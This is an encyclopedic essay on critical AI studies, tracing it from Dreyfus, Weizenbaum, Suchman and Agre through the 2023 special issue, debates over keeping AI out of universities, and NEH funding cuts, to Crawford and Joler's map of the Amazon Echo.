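# Critical AI studies: its origins, its claims about AI's political economy, and its disputes with technical AI research

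## What critical AI studies is and where it came from

Critical AI studies is a loose field of humanities and social research on the history, politics and ideas of artificial intelligence (AI) and the labour and resources it uses. Its scholars come from literature, media studies, sociology and the digital humanities, and most are not trying to make AI perform better. The name dates only from the late 2010s, but the arguments go back to the 1960s, and some of the people who first made them worked in AI laboratories.

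Three terms recur throughout this literature. Critique is the analysis of the assumptions, interests and power relations behind something that people present as neutral or natural. If a school district bought software that ranks teachers by their pupils' test scores, a statistician would check the ranking for errors, while a critic would ask who decided that test scores measure teaching and who gains when a dismissal seems to follow from a calculation. Political economy is the study of who owns, pays for, works on and profits from a system, and of the power this gives them. Applied to a free chatbot, it means finding out who pays for the computers, whether the people whose writing the chatbot was trained on got anything in return, and what the company expects to gain by giving the service away. Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make and use science and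 technology. An STS researcher might spend months on a hospital ward observing when nurses trust a program's infection warnings, when they ignore them, and what they type to silence them.

### How a model is trained

Critics today mostly study models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers start with random weights and let a training procedure change them. For a large language model, which produces text, the procedure works roughly as follows. The program takes in a stretch of text, say "The cat sat on the", and gives every possible next word a probability. The real text continues with "mat". If the model gave "mat" a probability of 2%, the procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9. (At 50% the penalty would have been about 0.7.) It then works backwards through the model,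 a step called backpropagation, to find which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, and makes those changes. This is repeated over enormous quantities of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, as Raley and Rhee (2023) note in *Critical AI*. Rehak (2025) explains in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that once training is over, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the input and starts again. Companies usually train the model further before release, shifting the weights towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly.

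All this takes data, chips, energy and people. The data are mostly text, images and code that other people made. The chips do many multiplications at once, and thousands of them may run for weeks. They use electricity and give off heat that the data centre must remove. People clean the data, label pictures, write sample answers and rate the results. Raley and Rhee mention ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that researchers used to train image recognition. Anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, helped to build it.

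### Skill that does not follow rules

The first critics of AI were looking at something quite different. In the 1950s and 1960s most researchers wrote programs by hand, with symbols for things in the world and rules for manipulating the symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led such a programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess it. (The contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, according to Brey (2001).)

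In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's 1957 forecasts with what programs had actually done. Simon had predicted, among other things, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A leading reviewer had celebrated a program for finding a new proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but the proof dated back to Pappus, around 300 AD. The chess program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice.

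Behind Dreyfus's mockery was an argument about how people play chess. The number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially, so no program can search them all. Simon thought that good players cut the search down with rules of thumb, which programmers could discover and copy. Dreyfus looked at a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves one by one. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the step-by-step work "counting out". He argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking each piece and its defenders, because a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions per move and this would have taken too many of them. If the player had found it by counting out quickly and unconsciously, there would have been no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting at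 the rook, since the fast process could have found the best move. Dreyfus concluded that zeroing in is a different process, in which the player's awareness of the whole board, at the edge of attention, makes one part of it look interesting.

This is decent evidence that people did not play chess the way the programs did, but much weaker evidence about what machines can do, because a machine need not play like a person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by counting out, on a scale no human could approach. Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, and AI systems now prove important theorems too. Dreyfus's idea of zeroing in has held up better than his pessimism. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, a network proposed promising moves, which it had been trained to identify without hand-written rules. A search then counted those moves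 out, so the combination was close to the two activities Dreyfus had described.

By 1988 the argument had become more general. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein to claim that everyday understanding is know-how, which need not rest on any theory. Using a hammer, for example, is a skill that makes sense only among other tools, purposes and social roles. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may simply learn how they typically behave, without acquiring any laws of common-sense physics that a programmer could write down. If so, AI researchers who tried to list the facts and rules of common sense could never finish. The brothers thought neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, might avoid the problem, since a network learns patterns without anyone spelling out a theory.

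They also doubted networks. A network has to generalise from its examples to new cases of the same type, and what counts as the same type depends on human purposes. The brothers suspected that a machine would need something like human needs, emotions and a body before it generalised as we do. Their criticism of rules has held up, since hand-written common sense never worked at scale and trained networks replaced it. The evidence so far is against the need for a body, because language models handle a great deal of everyday common sense without one.

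AI researchers took Dreyfus's original attack badly. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. The quarrel was partly about philosophy and partly about manners, and disputes between AI researchers and their critics still mix the two to some extent.

### What computers ought not to do

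In *ELIZA*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that became famous for seeming to hold a conversation. Its mechanism is simple. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword comes with templates for cutting the sentence into parts and recipes for putting the parts back together. Given "It seems that you hate me", one template finds "you", then any number of words, then "me". The matching recipe drops the opening, keeps "hate" and produces "What makes you think I hate you". A sentence of the form "I am BLAH" can become "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

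The best-known set of these rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who turns the client's words back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem ignorant without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, so the understanding comes from the user. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never meant to invent a chatbot, that he was building a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret one another, and that the program's fame obscured this purpose. Weizenbaum was already interested in illusion before ELIZA, and in 1962 he published a short article on a board-game program titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent".

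Weizenbaum was disturbed by how well the illusion worked. People who tried DOCTOR became emotionally involved with it within minutes and addressed it in intimate terms. Researchers later used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a computer with understanding because its output looks like human speech. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum made a moral argument, which *The Limits of Computation*, an article on his thought, quotes at length. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right, but wrote that "they ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach the right answer on a basis that no human being should accept. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book describes this as a distinction between deciding, which is calculation that people can program, and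 choosing, which takes judgment and draws on things like compassion. He had also raised a more practical worry in 1972, that when an institution acts on a computer's output, no person is responsible for it any more, so people have nobody to argue with.

Some of Dreyfus's predictions failed, but no improvement in the machines can by itself refute Weizenbaum's claim. Its weakness is the word "basis". If a program sentences more consistently than judges do and gives reasons that a court can examine, someone who cares mainly about outcomes will ask why the defendant should prefer a worse decision from a human. Weizenbaum's answer, that judgment has to come from someone who shares the human condition, will persuade only people who already lean that way. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on that answer. It applies to good and bad programs alike, and later critics have used it far more.

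### Plans, photocopiers and an AI laboratory

Dreyfus also sat on the thesis committee of Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, according to the acknowledgements in her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). The thesis became a book in 1987, and Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, considers it a landmark challenge to the assumptions of AI.

Cognitive scientists of the time held that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it at any level of detail, and that people understand each other by recognising each other's plans. Suchman took the opposite view, from recent social science, that plans derive from action in a particular situation. Someone with a route to the station still has to step round the roadworks, follow a crowd or turn back for an umbrella. They consult the route along the way, but it does not determine every step.

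Suchman's evidence came from people struggling with a Xerox photocopier that had a computerised help system. The system's designers had assumed that each user was carrying out a known plan, and the system offered instructions to match. But it could detect only a few traces of what users did, so it could not follow them. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes an interview in which Suchman says of the plan that "it doesn't literally get you from here to there". In 1993, Simon and Alonso Vera replied that symbolic programs can also react to circumstances, so improvised action needs no new kind of theory. That may be right about programs in general, but it doesn't refute Suchman's observation about the photocopier, which designers of interactive systems took seriously.

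Dreyfus and Suchman criticised AI from outside the field, whereas Philip Agre built AI systems and earned a doctorate from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988. His account of how he lost faith in AI is probably the best description of criticism from inside. Agre (1997) recalls arriving with little education beyond mathematics and computing, and finding that every research topic he tried led back to the same few solutions. He was preoccupied with planning, so he began recording his daily routines in a notebook in minute detail, including how the cutlery kept sliding towards the waste disposal while he washed up. As he wrote more, he found that his life looked less and less like carrying out plans.

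Agre found it nearly impossible to explain this to colleagues, and the core of the chapter is his account of why. In AI, a "plan" in a program was a specific data structure, but when researchers talked about people, words like "planning" covered any orderly behaviour. So when Agre denied that people live by plans in the narrow sense, his colleagues heard him deny that human behaviour has any order. They also told him to prove his point by building a better system, but if he built one, someone would say that it could be described as executing plans and so was nothing new.

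Agre went to Dreyfus and Suchman, who sent him to Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. At first he read these authors as if they were specifying a machine, which made them sound like mysticism. Then he stopped translating them into technical terms and learned their language on its own terms. With his fellow student David Chapman he worked on Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising instead of computing a plan in advance. Agre admits that Pengi still viewed its world from above, as a conventional program would, and had no real location in it, so it kept some of the assumptions that he and Chapman meant to escape. The paper on Pengi was widely cited, partly, he suspected, because the military had just become interested in autonomous battlefield robots.

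Agre ultimately recommended a critical technical practice. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, describes this as technical work that questions its own philosophical and cultural foundations and uses those questions to open new technical possibilities. For Agre, it meant doing both design and critique. A critic who thinks a project rests on a false idea of human beings should work out what problems that idea would cause in the program, then look for them. Any problems the critic finds can suggest what to change, but they don't prove that AI itself is impossible. If the expected problems don't appear, the critic has to ask why.

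The old approach to planning gave way mostly because other engineers built systems that scored better, the very test Agre had thought too narrow. That outcome doesn't refute his broader claim that technical terms carry philosophical assumptions their users no longer notice. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads him as treating AI as a mathematised form of philosophy. The humanities scholars Fabian Offert and Rita Raley, interviewed for UCHRI's *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, borrow his remark that AI "is philosophy underneath" to explain why machine learning is a subject for the humanities.

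### Software, data and discrimination

Between Agre's work and the arrival of the name "critical AI studies", several small fields began to study computing as part of culture. Scholars in software studies, which took shape in the 2000s, interpret ordinary programs the way a critic interprets a film or a building. Matthew Fuller, one of the field's founders, wrote an essay on Microsoft Word that read its menus and templates as a theory of what office work is. In 2006, Mark Marino proposed critical code studies, in which scholars would interpret source code as they do other writing, with attention to its history and intended readers.

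ELIZA shows why it is useful to study a program's original code. For decades people believed that Weizenbaum had written it in Lisp, the standard AI language. He had actually used MAD-SLIP, but the mistake persisted because he never published the full code. Researchers eventually found the code in his archives, and *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how they got it running again on a restored version of its original operating system. With the script from the 1966 paper, the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

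Critical data studies and critical algorithm studies followed in the 2010s, when companies and governments had begun to sort people by computer on a large scale. Scholars in critical data studies start from the observation that people decide what data to record, in which categories, and about whom. Scholars in critical algorithm studies look at how ranking and scoring systems work inside institutions, and may study the staff who run them as much as the mathematics. Adrian Mackenzie's *Machine Learners* (2017) extended these interests to machine learning, and Raley and Rhee single it out as an early example of humanities work that engages with the techniques in detail.

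Three books then brought the argument to a much wider public. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) began with a Google search for "black girls", which at the time returned pornography near the top. Noble argued that people treat a search engine like a library although an advertising company runs it, and that the ranking reflected commercial incentives along with old racist stereotypes. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2017) investigated three American systems for managing poor people: automated welfare eligibility in Indiana, a register that matched homeless people to housing in Los Angeles, and a score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicted which children were at risk of neglect. In Indiana, a missing document could count as a refusal to cooperate and end a family's benefits. Eubanks argued more broadly that such systems are a continuation of the poorhouse,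 because they put people who depend on public services under far closer surveillance than the well-off face. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) introduced the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while their makers present them as objective or even progressive. The term refers to the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South.

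None of the three depends on a view about whether machines can think, so more capable models do not undermine their work as they can Dreyfus's. Their work is more vulnerable than his in another way, because claims about particular systems can go out of date, as when Google changed the search results that Noble had described. Such a case can only suggest questions to ask about a new system, and answering them takes new evidence each time.

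### The name

The name was in use by 2018. That October, Jonathan Roberge, Michael Castelle and Thomas Crosbie organised a workshop in Montréal before the annual conference of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). The call for papers, AoIR's *CfP* (2018), asked how scholars could build a field "under the name of Critical AI Studies" that would be broad and still attend to detail. The organisers thought that older criticism, such as Dreyfus's attack on static systems of rules, did not fit machine learning, which worked differently. They proposed studying how machine learning produces knowledge, what kind of agency it has, and who governs it and for what purposes. They also observed that companies such as Google and Facebook gave away algorithms but kept the data, and so kept the advantage, a point that later writers would develop at length.

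*The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (Roberge and Castelle, 2021), which takes its title from the workshop, brings together historians, sociologists, and scholars of media and communication. It follows machine learning from the pattern-recognition research of the 1950s and 1960s to AlphaGo and election forecasting. Castelle, one of the editors, has a doctorate in sociology and a first degree in computer science. The book appeared in the same year as the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, the best-known critical article on language models, and two years before the special issue of the journal *American Literature* that Raley and Rhee introduced.

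In the book's introduction, the editors, Roberge and Castelle, also disagree with the people who were by then trying to make AI fair, accountable and transparent. Those people usually start with a harm, such as a hiring program that rejects women, and trace it to a cause, such as skewed training data. According to the review essay *Cultural Gradients and the Sociotechnics of Data*, Roberge and Castelle regard this approach as "largely (if unconsciously) a positivist project", meaning roughly that it models the study of social life on the natural sciences. An engineer might fairly answer that fixing the hiring program requires tracing the cause. The editors wanted to study the model and its social setting together, without treating either as the fixed starting point, and critical AI studies is still associated with that aim. When McKelvey and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of articles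 on AI and publicity after ChatGPT, they cited the book among four works that, for them, represented critical AI studies.

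## The 2023 special issue and the argument over what the field is

In June 2023 the journal *American Literature* published a special issue on critical AI, and later writers often take their definition of the field from its introduction. The editors, the literature scholars Raley and Rhee, called critical AI "a field in formation". They had stopped incorporating new developments in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the language model they had in mind was GPT-3, which few members of the public had used.

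### Tulips, and what "AI" covers

Their opening example is an artwork. In 2018 Anna Ridler photographed thousands of tulips in the Netherlands over three months and labelled the pictures by hand: dead, blooming, some stripes, no stripes. Hung in a grid as *Myriad (Tulips)*, the photographs look like an abstract pattern from across the room. Ridler then used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to make images that the discriminator misclassifies more often, until the generated tulips can pass for photographs. *Mosaic Virus*, the resulting work, shows tulips that never existed, an allusion to past Dutch speculation on tulip bulbs.

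Raley and Rhee like these works because Ridler labeled the images herself, while the makers of ImageNet left that task to anonymous workers. Anyone who reads her labels can see that somebody had to decide whether one faint streak counts as "some stripes". An artist can label several thousand flowers, but nobody could read, let alone label, all the text used to train a large language model. The other artwork Raley and Rhee praise, Stephanie Dinkins's talking sculpture *Not the Only One*, was trained on an even smaller dataset of oral histories from Dinkins, her aunt and her niece.

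The editors acknowledge that "AI" is a poor term for scholarship. They mention a meme in which statistics is ignored when it is called "machine learning" and draws a huge audience when it is called "AI". They still use the term, and for several things at once: technical arrangements, the practices around them, a concept, an ideology and a *dispositif*, Michel Foucault's term for the institutions, rules and knowledge through which power works. A program that screens job applicants involves all of these. It has a model based on a file of past hires, and it relies on the concept that a machine can detect suitability and the ideology that its choice is more neutral than a manager's. The *dispositif* includes the vendor's contract, the personnel department, employment law, and the applicants who rewrite their CVs to suit the program.

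Such a broad definition lets a critic follow a problem wherever it leads. It also makes arguments hard to settle, because when someone refutes a claim about the model, the critic may reply that the claim was really about the ideology. Agre had a similar problem with the two meanings of "planning".

To guard against vagueness, Raley and Rhee ask critics to have three kinds of literacy. Critics need enough technical literacy to follow code and the online repositories where programmers share it, and enough sociocultural literacy to analyse how AI relates to new forms of capital and a new global class of managers. They also need historical literacy, which includes the history of neural networks, cybernetics, probability, computer graphics and games. Hardly anyone has all three, so the editors expect scholars to learn what they lack through practical work in laboratories, archives and classrooms,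 as humanities scholars did earlier with biotechnology and nanotechnology.

The editors propose five lines of research. One is the history of AI, which talk about the present and the future tends to crowd out. Another is the human, meaning who counts as one and how recommendation systems shape the people who use them. Under epistemology, the study of knowledge, they want scholars to ask how AI systems sort the world into machine-readable categories. Rhetoric and aesthetics covers films, novels and artworks about AI, which the editors include a little warily because they don't want the field to be mainly about such works.

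The remaining line is interpretability, the technical researchers' word for explaining what happens inside a model. Raley and Rhee recall an AlphaGo move that DeepMind's own team could not explain, and an acclaimed schoolteacher who lost a job because of a program's inexplicable decision. They suggest that interpretability is an ideal subject for literary scholars, who interpret for a living. But the two activities have less in common than the word suggests. A researcher who thinks that some part of a model detects sarcasm can switch that part off and see whether the output changes, while a reader of a poem has no such test. Literary training might help more with the earlier step of deciding whether "sarcasm" is the right name for whatever that part responds to.

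The editors also printed statements by six researchers, whose concerns differ widely. David Berry fears that scholars will be captivated by the mathematics and forget to ask who owns and controls "the means of cognition". M. Beatrice Fazi wants to study computation as a kind of thought in its own right, without measuring it against brains. Orit Halpern connects neural networks to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people and that no single mind can hold it. Colin Milburn writes that teachers can't simply forbid students to use AI, so they should teach students how the models work and how to collaborate with them.

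In October 2023 the field got its own journal, *Critical AI*, edited by Lauren Goodlad, a professor of English at Rutgers University. Her slogan for it, "humanities in the loop", adapts "human in the loop", the engineers' term for a person supervising an automated process. In *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, Leonard (2024) quotes her as hoping to bring the interpretive disciplines into dialogue with technologists who want to build accountable technology in the public interest. Her aim is more practical than that of most contributors to the special issue. The journal reached its fourth volume in 2026. According to Critical AI, the Rutgers initiative behind the journal, its teaching materials teach students to approach new tools as researchers rather than users.

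### Whether critics help to build what they criticise

Raley and Rhee kept the word "AI" for convenience. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, thinks the convenient word has a drawback, because arguing about "AI" helps make it look like a single thing that everybody takes for granted. If a newspaper asks whether AI should decide who gets bail, supporters and opponents alike accept that there is something called AI that could decide, though the program in question may be a points score based on age and past arrests. Both sides also treat the score as part of a momentous technology, which benefits its vendor because that reputation attracts further investment. Suchman doesn't deny that powerful techniques exist, but she wants critics to ask where a particular one operates, who controls it and what it does there.

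This is a good rule for writing about bail scores. It is hard to test as a claim about causes, because nobody knows whether AI companies would raise less money if their critics changed their vocabulary. The word "AI" also refers to something more unified than it used to, because one large model can now translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph, which took three separate systems ten years ago. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues something similar to Suchman. It describes a series of "decoys" that draw scholars, critics, journalists and policymakers into helping to construct the industry's project while they think they are examining it.

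A September 2026 conference panel shows what taking the advice could look like. Schjøtt, Thylstrup and Ravn convened it to discuss what is "critical" and what is "AI" in critical AI studies. One team of speakers had collected 229 AI projects in the Danish public sector. The procurement documents pointed to Danish IT companies and public–private partnerships, but when the team examined the underlying cloud services, model designs and software libraries, it found global platform corporations acting as subcontractors. A general essay on AI and power would have missed this finding about Danish procurement. Another group proposed "decentering" AI. During fieldwork on the data work behind models, they had noticed that older systems of labour exploitation kept displacing AI as the subject. If that happens often, it's awkward for a field with "AI" in its name, since the best studies may belong to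 labour history or the sociology of the state.

### Studying particular models

Raley is also one of the field's sharper critics. In the UCHRI interview, she and Fabian Offert complain that critical AI is at its core "speculative close reading", in which scholars interpret AI as "a media discourse" and neglect the techniques and systems under discussion. They grant that this approach is useful because general language lets more people join in, which matters in politics. But a lot of the resulting work doesn't depend on how any model operates.

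Offert and Raley call their alternative critical machine learning studies. Enlarging a model and training it for longer changes what it can do, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Technical researchers therefore speak of studying a "snapshot", one model at one moment, and Offert and Raley want critics to do the same. One of their examples is a program that could recognise cows but failed on a photograph of a cow on a beach. It had learned to identify a cow as an object in front of green pasture, which was enough to get the right answers in training. Engineers call this shortcut learning, and Offert and Raley also see in it an old philosophical problem, the difference between a thing and a representation of it. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes would not have let a critic predict this failure, but understanding the shortcut suggests what to test next, such as a photograph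 of a camel in the snow.

They teach in the same way. In class, the make-up patterns that people shared some years ago to defeat face recognition lead to a technical discussion, because they work only against a narrow class of models. Students also read a notorious 2018 paper that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They list its assumptions about sexuality and about what AI can do, and they immediately see many of its flaws, which makes the "black box" less mysterious.

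Offert and Raley say they do not want to improve models or help computer science, whereas Goodlad wants to work with technologists. They also admit that studies of a model at one moment become dated. GPT-2, the model Raley worked on, is a poor guide to a chatbot of 2026. Leonard, however, thinks technical detail will keep the field's work useful once the current excitement is over, and advises scholars to write "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is". The transformer is the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and it still underlies most language models. Leonard and Offert may both be right, because a design outlasts the individual models built on it, so a careful study of the transformer will probably stay useful longer than one of GPT-2.

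### Keeping AI out of the university

All these scholars assume that the way to criticise AI is to get closer to it, but others want universities to keep it out. In June 2025 a group of academics in the Netherlands addressed a letter to the country's universities, which circulated in Dutch as *Open brief* (2025) and in English as *Open Letter* (2025). It asked universities to resist the introduction of AI into their software systems, ban it in student assignments as they ban essay mills, stop repeating the industry's hype, strengthen the academic freedom that staff need to uphold these principles, and keep discussion of AI free of conflicts of interest from company funding. By January 2026 the letter had 1,650 signatures. Many of the initiators work on computing or cognition. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, for example, are computational cognitive scientists in a department with "Artificial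 Intelligence" in its name. They object to companies using that term for their products because they consider it the name of an academic discipline.

Guest, van Rooij and sixteen others then wrote a position paper. In the 2025 preprint, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues complained that academics, their students and their employers had no say in the spread of AI, because rejecting it in teaching and research does not count as a valid position. In the journal version, published in May 2026, Guest and colleagues emphasize vocabulary more. They write that people use phrases like "generative AI" to dazzle and to avoid scrutiny, which is close to Suchman's complaint, though they draw a much more practical conclusion.

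Their central comparison is with tobacco. As Guest explains in Radboud University's *‘Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary’*, tobacco companies used to cite university research they had funded as evidence that smoking was healthy, and van Rooij adds that the AI industry now funds a lot of research on AI. The comparison is sound as an argument about funding, because readers have reason to distrust a study whose sponsor profits from the result, whether or not the product is harmful. It is weaker as an argument about the product, since smoking has few benefits to weigh against its harms and AI clearly has uses. The paper's proponents also told Radboud University that AI cannot produce academic work of real quality. That is no longer true, since AI systems have proved theorems.

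The argument about learning doesn't depend on that claim. Guest argues that students who automate their writing and thinking never acquire the skills, and cannot repair anything when it breaks. This argument gets stronger as the models improve, because students have more reason to hand over the work if AI writes better essays.

Replication Index's *Against the “Against* (2025), a reply written with the help of ChatGPT, accuses Guest and colleagues of treating all use of AI as uncritical. It argues that people should not read textbooks or journal articles uncritically either, yet nobody proposes to ban those. The charge fits the ban on AI in assignments, which would apply to careful and careless students alike. But the ban is meant to make students do the exercise themselves, and a student who uses AI to do it, however carefully, has not.

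*The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025) makes the opposite case from within the humanities. It uses the example of Joseph Jacotot, a French teacher who guided Dutch-speaking students through a French novel without knowing any Dutch. On this view, teachers today cannot do the same with AI, because nobody can teach a critical attitude to tools they refuse to use. Those who withdraw out of fear or principle "abdicate their role". The article also cites a 2024 survey in which 86% of students already used AI in their studies. Guest says that large numbers of students would favour a ban. Both can be true, since a student may use a chatbot because everyone else does and still want a ban.

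Some positions are stricter than Guest's and others more permissive. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) rejects generative AI in schools and colleges altogether, citing exploited labour and pirated art among other harms. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026), by a cosmologist, accepts that astronomers will need AI to handle the data from the next observatories, but asks researchers to use it with restraint. The Rutgers initiative's guide for teachers, *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, combines a section on existing harms with suggestions for updating assignments. The differences arise partly because Milburn and the Rutgers group focus on what students should know about AI, while Guest and colleagues focus on who decided to install it. A university could act on both concerns by teaching a course on language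 models and removing the chatbot from its office software.

### A quarter of the conference

Dawn Nafus, an anthropologist who used to run a research laboratory at Intel, wonders whether scholars are paying AI too much attention. She reports on the Seattle meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), a leading association for STS scholars, in *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, which 4S published in March 2026. Nafus went through the programme by hand and found that 329 of the 1,389 presentations, roundtables and other activities (24%), including her own talk, were squarely about AI. She judged mostly by title and left out talks on data in general, social media and robotics.

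Nafus objects partly because other topics lose out and partly because the writing suffers. When the anthropologist Annemarie Mol wrote a book about atherosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries, she could not assume that her readers cared, so she had to show them what broader issue the disease illustrated. People who write about AI can skip that step because everyone already agrees that AI is important, but they then lose the chance to conclude that some part of it isn't. Nafus thinks a good deal of work ends up in a "muddled middle", with no political effect and no fresh insight, and she recommends asking whether each topic needs analysis or advocacy.

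The point about skipped justification seems right, and it applies well beyond STS. Whether 24% is too much depends partly on what one expects of AI. Nafus relies on the view that much of AI is a con and that a bubble will soon burst, but a scholar who expects AI to change work, schools and science may find a quarter reasonable. Counting titles also does not measure how much attention has moved. A talk on AI in a hospital may be mainly about the hospital, and the same speaker might have given it ten years ago as a talk on medical records.

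### Who pays

Leonard, who surveyed the field's American projects from the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues that critical AI scholars build their reputations on the claim that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters say, yet rely on public excitement about AI for their readers and much of their funding. The survey has some evidence for this. In 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, announced $2.72 million for five new research centres on AI, at the University of California, Davis, Bard College, North Carolina State University, the University of Oklahoma and the University of Richmond. According to Leonard, neither Richmond's director nor any of Oklahoma's three co-directors had published scholarly work on AI. That doesn't make them unsuitable, since people entering a new field have to come from other ones, but it suggests that the money attracted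 them.

The five grants were small, at $2.49 million altogether, and the announced total apparently includes $226,602 in matching funds for Richmond. Each centre would have had roughly $165,000 a year for three years. Other money came from private foundations and, in one case, from the AI industry, when a donation from Google helped the National Humanities Center develop fifteen undergraduate courses on responsible AI.

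Leonard worried about what would happen to the field when the AI boom ended, but it lost funding while the boom continued, after a change of government. On 2 April 2025, as OU Daily reports, the NEH terminated Oklahoma's grant of $498,129, three months before the centre was due to start work. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Richmond also lost its grant of $491,863, after two years of preparation. UC Davis probably lost its grant too, since CalMatters' *California colleges lost millions in humanities purge. Their projects might not recover* reports that all but one of the 29 Californian campuses with live NEH projects lost funding. The NEH explained in a letter to one campus that it was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda". The cuts did not single out critics of AI. The Daily Princetonian (2026) reports that they affected over 1,200 researchers,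 including a historian writing about witchcraft in western India, and that a year later some grantees had changed their research methods and how they look for funding.

The programme for AI centres continued for a few months after these terminations. In the summer of 2025, NEH awarded $500,000, plus up to $250,000 in matching funds, for a new centre at Georgetown University (NEH, 2025). The agency has since cancelled the programme for the 2026 fiscal year, according to NEH's *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence*. That leaves American scholars in the field more dependent on their own universities and on private foundations such as Mellon, which in 2023 gave $1.3 million to a network of universities in Atlanta.

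## The Amazon Echo map and the claim that AI is an extractive industry

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) uses a large diagram and an accompanying essay to follow the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, from the ore in the ground to the dump. Kate Crawford was a researcher at Microsoft and New York University, and Vladan Joler was a professor at the Academy of Arts in Novi Sad, Serbia. Five years later, Suchman asked critics to do something similar by studying particular techniques in the places where they operate.

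The essay opens with a scene from an Amazon advertisement. A woman carries a sleeping child into a room, says "Alexa, turn on the hall lights", and the lights go on. Alexa is an assistant program that runs on Amazon's computers far away. The Echo itself is little more than microphones, a speaker and an internet connection. Crawford and Joler argue that this small convenience depends on minerals, labour and data, and they call the supply of all three "extractive". In this literature, extraction means taking something while leaving others to bear the harm and expense.

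### From the ore to the dump

The map traces the Echo from left to right, from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal as waste in the earth. It traces a spoken command from top to bottom, from the user to the recorded human knowledge on which Amazon trains its models.

The left side of the map shows the mines, where the listed hazards are cave-ins, floods, gas explosions and acid drainage into streams. The ore goes to smelters and refiners. Refining one ton of rare earths, a group of metals used in loudspeakers and many other components, leaves about 75 cubic metres of acidic waste water and about a ton of radioactive residue. Component makers use poisonous gases such as arsine and phosphine. For the assembly plants, Crawford and Joler list illegal working hours, badly paid overtime, crowded dormitories and the exploitation of interns. The map then shows ships and warehouses, followed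 by the customer's living room.

Crawford and Joler draw the same small triangle at each of these stages. It represents Marx's account of production, in which workers use tools and materials to make a product and the owner keeps the profit. Each product becomes material for the next triangle, so a finished Echo contains the work of the miner, the smelter, the chip maker and the assembler. They compare this to the Sierpinski triangle, a shape made of smaller and smaller copies of itself.

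The command leaves the house through a router and travels to an Amazon data centre over the internet, which includes about 900,000 kilometres of submarine cable. Programs there work out which action the speaker wants, carry it out and turn the reply into speech. If the woman repeats or rewords the command, the first answer probably failed, and Amazon can use that to improve the system. The essay therefore describes her as a customer, a resource, a worker and a product at once.

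Below the data centre Crawford and Joler place the people who prepare training data. Some are salaried researchers and programmers. Others do small paid tasks on Mechanical Turk, translate TED talks as volunteers, or click on pictures of street signs to prove to a website that they are human. (The pay of Kenyan data workers became the best-known case of this kind a few years later.)

The right-hand side of the map covers disposal. Some discarded devices go to recycling companies and others to informal dismantlers, who often work without masks in badly ventilated rooms and breathe in lead and cadmium. Whatever nobody can resell or melt down is buried.

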